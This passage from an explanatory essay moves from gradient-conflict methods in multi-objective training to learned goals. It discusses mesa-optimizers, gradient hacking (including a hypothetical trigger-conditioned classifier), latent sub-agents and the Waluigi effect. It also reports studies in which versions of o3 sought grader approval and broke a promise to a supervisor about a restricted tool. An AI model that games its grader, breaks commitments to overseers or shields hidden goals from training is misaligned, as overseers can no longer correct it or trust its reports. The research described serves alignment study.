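Mathematics and chat still interfered with each other when every batch contained both. Cai and colleagues found that the two domains' gradients often conflicted, and that how much they conflicted varied considerably between parts of the network. Their method, *Modular Gradient Surgery*, therefore applies PCGrad separately to each module, such as the attention or feed-forward block of one layer, and changes the gradients only in modules where the domains conflict.

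Suppose a network has two modules with two parameters each. The mathematics gradient is (1, 0) in module A and (2, 0) in module B, while the chat gradient is (−1, 1) in A and (1, 0) in B. The inner products are −1 and +2. Their sum is positive, so ordinary PCGrad would leave the gradients unchanged. Applying PCGrad to each module separately changes only module A, where the combined gradient goes from (0, 1) to (0.5, 1.5). To first order, a small step then improves mathematics by 6.5 units instead of 6, while chat still improves by 4. If a conflict in one module instead made the total negative, ordinary PCGrad would also edit modules where the domains agree.

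Ordinary PCGrad in effect sets one λ for the whole network at each step, while the modular version sets a separate λ for each module. No weighting of the whole losses can reproduce this, so the modular version could reach results that a tuned weighted sum cannot, though they may not be better.

The table shows average scores on tests of mathematics, chat, instruction following and general knowledge. The models in the last two columns were also trained on instruction following.

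| Method | Llama, two domains | Qwen, two domains | Llama, three domains | Qwen, three domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain mixing | 25.9 | 40.4 | 27.3 | 44.6 |
| PCGrad on the whole network | 30.1 | 44.2 | 30.3 | 43.0 |
| Modular Gradient Surgery | 30.2 | 44.9 | 32.6 | 45.0 |

With two domains, Modular Gradient Surgery scored 4.3 and 4.5 points higher than plain mixing, but ordinary PCGrad achieved almost all of that gain, so working module by module added little. With three domains, working module by module made a clearer difference on Llama, while on Qwen the method's advantage over plain mixing shrank to 0.4 points.

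Much of the two-domain gain on Qwen comes from AlpacaEval, which measures how often a judge prefers the model's answers to those of a reference model. Qwen's score on that test rose from 26.2 to 59.3, while its mathematics average rose only from 58.9 to 60.0. Training on mathematics alone gave 61.3, so adding chat would still have done slight harm if mathematics were the main objective. With chat as the main objective, the result would have been little different from training on chat alone for about as many steps, which averaged 50.7 on the chat tests compared with the method's 50.6.

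The doubts about PCGrad's earlier results also apply here, because the plain mixture in the table used equal amounts of mathematics and chat. Cai and colleagues also tried mixtures with 10% and 90% mathematics and found that these still fell short of the best single-domain models. But they did not compare Modular Gradient Surgery with a mixture tuned for the best average, or with tuned loss weights.

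Overhead is a weaker objection to PCGrad here than in its earlier uses. Each prompt belongs to only one domain, so computing separate gradients does not require processing the same examples twice. The projections took about 163 seconds in a 30-hour run, although storing the extra gradients takes more memory.

Unlike PCGrad, other gradient-editing methods for language models are designed to follow the weights that designers assign to each objective. In *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) adapt CAGrad to train models on pairs of better and worse answers. Their version limits each objective's share of the correction according to its assigned weight, so an objective with a small weight cannot dominate. They prove that any point where training settles is also a stationary point of the ordinary weighted loss. Any advantage over the weighted sum would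 therefore have to come from reaching a better stationary point or reaching one sooner.

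## Do these findings apply to goals a network has learned?

A goal that a network learns during training has no formula to differentiate and no weighting to adjust, unlike the losses and rewards in the experiments so far. End-to-end training on a single loss L updates every parameter using the gradient of L.

Suppose a network has two parts, with parameters a and b. A small step of gradient descent changes the loss by about

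−η(‖∂L/∂a‖² + ‖∂L/∂b‖²).

Both terms in the brackets are squares, so to first order neither part's update can undo the other's progress. The parts can still interfere with each other through curvature. If L = ½(a + b − 1)² and both parameters start at 0, a step with η = 1 in either parameter alone would bring the loss to zero. Changing both at once overshoots to a + b = 2 and leaves the loss at 0.5, where it began. But this interference does not come from a difference in goals, and halving the learning rate removes it.

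If researchers had a formula G(θ) for how well a network satisfies some learned goal, they could compute the cosine between its gradient and the gradient of the loss. This would show whether training on the loss also promotes the goal at that step. But the training program never adds the gradient of G to the update, so gradient surgery would have no second gradient to edit.

### Goals that agree only in training

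*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* explains how a learned goal could still differ from the loss. A mesa-optimizer searches through possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on an objective represented inside it, called its *mesa-objective*. Many trained systems have no such objective. Hubinger and colleagues think ordinary image classifiers generally don't search, just as a bottle cap keeps water in a bottle without searching for anything.

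Training selects a mesa-objective only by its results on the training data. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent that is rewarded for reaching the door in a maze, where every door in training is red. The agent could learn to seek doors or to seek red things. If a new maze has blue doors and other objects that are red, an agent that learned to seek red things will navigate skilfully to a red object instead of the door. They call such an agent *pseudo-aligned*.

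Measuring gradient conflict could not have revealed the difference between the two goals. If nothing else in the training mazes is red, every route earns the same reward under both goals, so their gradients are identical and have a cosine of 1 throughout training. The goals reward different routes only in mazes that the agent has not seen.

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied this kind of failure through agents' behaviour. They trained agents on more than 100 different sequences of tasks and observed them in more than 250 environments unlike the training ones. Salient features, as colour might be in the maze example, were one influence on how the agents behaved in the new environments.

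In their essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Garrabrant and Demski list three reasons why an agent might end up with parts that work against each other. One is subgoals, as with the stair-builder that ignores the house. Another is *pointers*. A subsystem is usually too small to carry the whole goal, so it has to work from an indirect signal of that goal. This makes it hard to give the subsystem a task without also rewarding it for merely convincing the larger system that the task is done.

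The third is search. When designers find a program by searching a large space of possibilities, the program may have its own objective. Garrabrant and Demski expect this objective to be a useful shortcut, because a program that repeated the original search would save no effort. For example, a search for something that makes pizza might find something that enjoys kneading dough. The shortcut only has to work on the examples that the search checks.

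Not all of these arguments describe competition between parts of a network. Hubinger and colleagues use "mesa-optimizer" to mean a whole network that carries out a search, and they warn against reading it as a smaller agent hidden inside the network. The mismatch is then between the objective of the whole network's search and the objective its designers trained it on, so it can be misleading to picture one component winning at the expense of another.

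### Why training tends to remove a harmful part

Some alignment researchers worry about a form of *gradient hacking* in which part of a network could protect its own goal by making the network perform worse whenever training moves away from that goal. Leo Gao argues in *Towards Deconfusing Gradient Hacking* that the usual picture of gradient hacking is confused, because the loss is a fixed function of all the parameters. Setting some of them selects a point on this function but cannot change its shape.

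It can look otherwise if one considers only the remaining parameters, because their loss does depend on the part in question. But gradient descent changes that part too. A small change to the one-parameter example shows the effect. Let the loss be

(θ − 10)² + a²θ²,

where a belongs to a part of the network that penalizes θ for moving away from 0. If a were fixed at 1, this would be the earlier joint loss with λ = 1, and training would stop at θ = 5. But the loss also has a slope of 2aθ² with respect to a, so training shrinks the penalty. Starting from θ = 5 and a = 1 with a step size of 0.01, three steps reduce a² from 1 to about 0.015, and θ then goes on to 10. An auxiliary loss keeps its influence because training cannot change λ, whereas a learned penalty is made of parameters that training can change.

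According to Gao, any case of gradient hacking must therefore fall into one of three classes:

- *Convergent*: training settles at a local minimum of the loss that also happens to serve the part's goal. For example, one solution might always give the best output and have a loss of 0, while another does something dangerous 1% of the time and has a loss of 0.1. Training could get stuck at the second.
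- *Nonconvergent*: training never reaches a minimum, perhaps because of rounding errors or an irregular loss function. Engineers also often stop training large models before they converge, to save computation.
- *Nonstationary*: the loss changes during training. In reinforcement learning, the agent's actions affect which data it learns from next, so the network can influence its own future training.

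Gao suspects that nothing dramatic happens in practice in the first class, but has no rigorous argument. The third class is the hardest to rule out. Something similar already happens on a small scale in actor-critic agents, where the critic, without any intent, influences the actor through the data even when no gradient passes between them.

Gao's argument also does not rule out a part of the network that never raises the training loss. Suppose the penalty a²θ² applies to only a fraction q of the training examples. The slope with respect to a is then 2aqθ², which is zero when q = 0, so training does not change a. Gao's example is a network that classifies handwritten digits perfectly unless its input contains the solution to a famous unsolved factoring problem, in which case it outputs a plan to destroy the world. Its training loss is the same as that of a harmless classifier.

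So Gao's argument is compatible with the one about mesa-optimizers. Gradient descent tends to remove a goal that increases the training loss, but the agent's goal of seeking red things does not increase it. A penalty on complexity might favour the simpler network, though Gao doubts that common penalties such as weight decay measure complexity well enough.

### Sub-agents as probability distributions

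Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2026), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, avoid the lack of separate gradients by defining sub-agents through a network's outputs. Each sub-agent is a probability distribution P_i over possible outcomes, such as the next token. Its utility for an outcome o is log P_i(o), so the model treats what a sub-agent predicts as what it prefers. The whole agent combines them by *logarithmic pooling*:

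P(o) = (1/Z) Π P_i(o)^β_i,

where the weights β_i add up to 1 and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. This amounts to taking a weighted sum of the sub-agents' log-probabilities. It resembles the way many networks add up contributions to a score for each outcome before turning the scores into probabilities.

A sub-agent benefits from joining if its average utility is at least as high under P as under its own P_i. Lee and colleagues show that this holds exactly when its utility has nonnegative covariance with the ratio P(o)/P_i(o). This condition has the same form as the covariance law for rewards.

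Two sub-agents that disagree can both benefit from pooling only if there are three or more outcomes. With two outcomes, the pooled probability lies between their own probabilities, so at least one sub-agent's favourite outcome gets a lower probability than that sub-agent gave it. In the example below, with three outcomes, two sub-agents have equal weights and the same favourite, C, but each gives almost no probability to the other's second choice.

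| Distribution | A | B | C | Average utility for sub-agent 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sub-agent 1 | 29.9% | 0.1% | 70.0% | −0.62 |
| Sub-agent 2 | 0.1% | 29.9% | 70.0% | – |
| Logarithmic pool | 2.4% | 2.4% | 95.3% | −0.53 |
| Plain average | 15.0% | 15.0% | 70.0% | −1.47 |

The logarithmic pool concentrates probability on the outcome both sub-agents favour, which raises sub-agent 1's utility and, by symmetry, sub-agent 2's. A plain average makes both worse off. Lee and colleagues prove that, for any number of outcomes, plain averaging never makes some sub-agents better off without making others worse off.

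Logarithmic pooling also fails for some sets of sub-agents, because no choice of positive weights makes all of them better off. Even when a sub-agent gains from joining, a smaller sub-agent inside it can lose.

Lee and colleagues apply the model to the *Waluigi effect*, a reported tendency for language models trained to be helpful to become easier to prompt into the opposite persona. They prove that if a helpful persona gains enough weight while the model's overall output probabilities stay nearly fixed, either some persona opposed to it must gain weight or others that agree with it must lose weight. This result depends heavily on the assumption of nearly fixed outputs, but designers usually train a model to be helpful because they want its outputs to change.

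No one has tested whether the sub-agents in this theory correspond to anything inside a trained network. Outputs alone cannot settle this, because in this theory any distribution can be split into any number of different sub-agents. A model that gives two outcomes 50% each could be an equal pool of (80%, 20%) and (20%, 80%), of (90%, 10%) and (10%, 90%), or of countless other pairs. Lee and colleagues therefore present their results as a theoretical baseline and do not claim to have identified personas or circuits in any particular model. To test the theory, researchers would need an independent way to find such components and then check whether their weights change during training as the theorems predict.

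### Reward-seeking in versions of o3

The most direct evidence about learned objectives comes from behavioural experiments. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI and the safety lab Apollo Research asked whether reinforcement learning teaches language models to seek the approval of their *grader*, the automated process that scores their answers, instead of doing what users or developers want. They call this *reward-seeking*. It is normally hard to detect because both aims lead to the same answer whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour.

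Their method separates the two aims by changing what the model believes:

1. Write a large set of artificial documents, such as news articles and textbooks, which state that the grader rewards one feature of an answer while another authority prefers the opposite.
2. Fine-tune one copy of the model on these documents and a second copy on documents that state the reverse.
3. Give both copies the same tasks, without mentioning these preferences, and compare how often each produces the feature.

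*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a shorter account of the study, defines the *grader gap* as how often the model shows the feature when it believes the grader wants it, minus how often it does so when it believes the grader wants the opposite. The second copy matters because documents about a coding style might make a model use that style more often just by reminding it that the style exists.

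They applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. The grader gap rose as reinforcement learning went on, averaged over 14 coding evaluations and three harmless features, such as the type of quotation mark. Gaps between authorities other than the grader changed comparatively little.

A test of honesty gave a more worrying result. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, but then could not finish its task without it. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

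| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

In the late version, 87% was close to the rate before any fine-tuning on documents, so most of the gap arose because believing that the grader rewards honesty made the model far more honest. In the early version, both sets of documents reduced broken promises well below the original rate, probably because they drew attention to honesty in general.

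Højmark and colleagues also tested the method on models whose dispositions they knew. They trained three copies of the open model gpt-oss-120b, one to please the user, one the grader and one OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, each copy had the largest gap in favour of the authority it had learned to please. Another version, which Redwood Research had trained to cheat on tests, had an average grader gap of 86 points on one coding feature, compared with 33 for the original model.

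The effect may not be general. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), and did not find the effect. This was a short-course project that used a different model, so it is stronger evidence about how widely the result applies than about whether it holds for o3.

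The grader gap is a difference in behaviour, and Højmark and colleagues' account of the study reports no measurements of gradient conflict. The gap also doesn't show that o3 is a mesa-optimizer. Their definition requires a model to represent its grader and act on its beliefs about the grader, but not to search internally for ways to satisfy an objective. It also covers both models that value approval for its own sake and models that want it only as a means to something else.

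Reward-seeking also differs from most of the earlier examples because a reward-seeker can score very well on the training reward while failing to do what engineers intended that reward to encourage. No formula exists for that intention, so researchers can't compute its gradient. When the grader makes a mistake, training works directly against the intended behaviour, but a researcher who looked only at the training reward would see nothing wrong.

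### How a trait can spread without its own reward

Training can make a trait more common even if the reward doesn't depend on it. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) studies this effect, which it calls *trait hitchhiking*, using the Price equation, a formula from evolutionary biology. In one simulation, the reward depended only on the quality of an action, and the experimenters varied how strongly another trait was correlated with quality. Over repeated GRPO updates, the trait became more common when the correlation was positive and rarer when it was negative.

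The covariance law also applies when a trait takes the place of a second reward. Suppose half of a model's answers mention the grader, and 60% of those are right, compared with 40% of the others. The covariance between mentioning the grader and being right is 0.5 × 0.6 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.05. In an idealized step, the share of answers that mention the grader grows by about 0.05η, even though the reward depends only on whether answers are right. If no answer mentioned the grader, the covariance would be zero and the trait could not spread.

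Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, aims at a more general account. It introduces *Trait Selection Decomposition*, a mathematical framework that describes which training pressures make a trait more or less common, and tests it on different models and reinforcement-learning setups. The purpose is to find the pressures that favour misaligned traits so that developers can change them. The framework is meant to explain how often a trait occurs, and a trait can become more common with or without gradient conflict.

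A learned goal might spread because gradients from different environments agree. *Physics of RL* explores this with a simple mathematical model of an agent learning in many environments at once. In each attempt, the agent either reasons about how to get reward or uses a skill specific to that environment. Both approaches can eventually earn full reward, and each improves faster the more the agent uses it.

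Suppose what an agent learns about reward-seeking in one environment carries over to each of the others at half strength, while its specific skills do not carry over. With ten environments and the same amount of use in each, reward-seeking then improves 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5 times as fast as it would with one, and the specific skills improve no faster. In simulations, adding enough environments let reward-seeking win even when it was rare at the start, as long as it gave some advantage on average and carried over at least as well as the specific skills.

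This is a hypothesis, not a finding about real networks. One of the model's assumptions, which the post describes as unrealistic, is that getting better at a task directly does not help the agent when it reasons about reward. If the hypothesis is right, gradient surgery would not stop the mechanism, because the environments all reinforce the same unwanted strategy.

### Where the analogy holds

A learned goal, like an auxiliary loss, can help while it agrees with the main objective and do harm once the two diverge. In the one-parameter example, the auxiliary loss starts to oppose the main one during training, so a run with λ = 0 reveals the harm, whereas the agent that seeks red things can earn a perfect training reward and fail only later.

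Loss terms and learned goals also persist for different reasons. Designers fix the weight of a loss term, but a learned goal persists only if it helps training, doesn't hurt it, or falls under one of Gao's exceptions. The most carefully measured harm, a main loss kept too high by another term, is therefore a poor guide to what a learned goal would do.

Gradient cosines and gradient surgery apply least to learned goals. In the maze example, even if researchers correctly guessed the unwanted goal the network had learned and wrote it as a loss, the cosine between its gradient and the intended goal's gradient would be 1 on the training data. Projecting each update at right angles to the unwanted goal's gradient would then remove the whole update, and training would stop.

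The projection could help only with data on which the goals disagree, such as mazes with blue doors. Designers who have such data can add it to the training set. Adding data may not work against reward-seeking, as Højmark and colleagues point out, because a model that correctly predicts what the grader will reward will earn full reward on the new cases too.

Results about components with their own losses apply more readily to systems built from separately trained models than to a goal within one network. When a network is trained end to end, every part receives a gradient from the final output, which blocks trained in isolation do not.

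Researchers can also study learned goals by comparing two models. Højmark and colleagues made two versions of a model that differed in one respect and compared how the versions behaved. This comparison can reveal that a model is disposed to please its grader, but it does not show how much better the model would have been without that disposition. A run without the auxiliary loss does show how much better a model would have been without that loss.

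The covariance law applies best to learned goals, because it describes responses and does not require each objective to have its own loss. Researchers need only a way to tell which responses show the trait, as they can when a model writes about its grader in its reasoning. In the mazes with red doors, however, an agent that seeks doors and one that seeks red things would take the same routes, so researchers could not tell from behaviour which goal an agent had.
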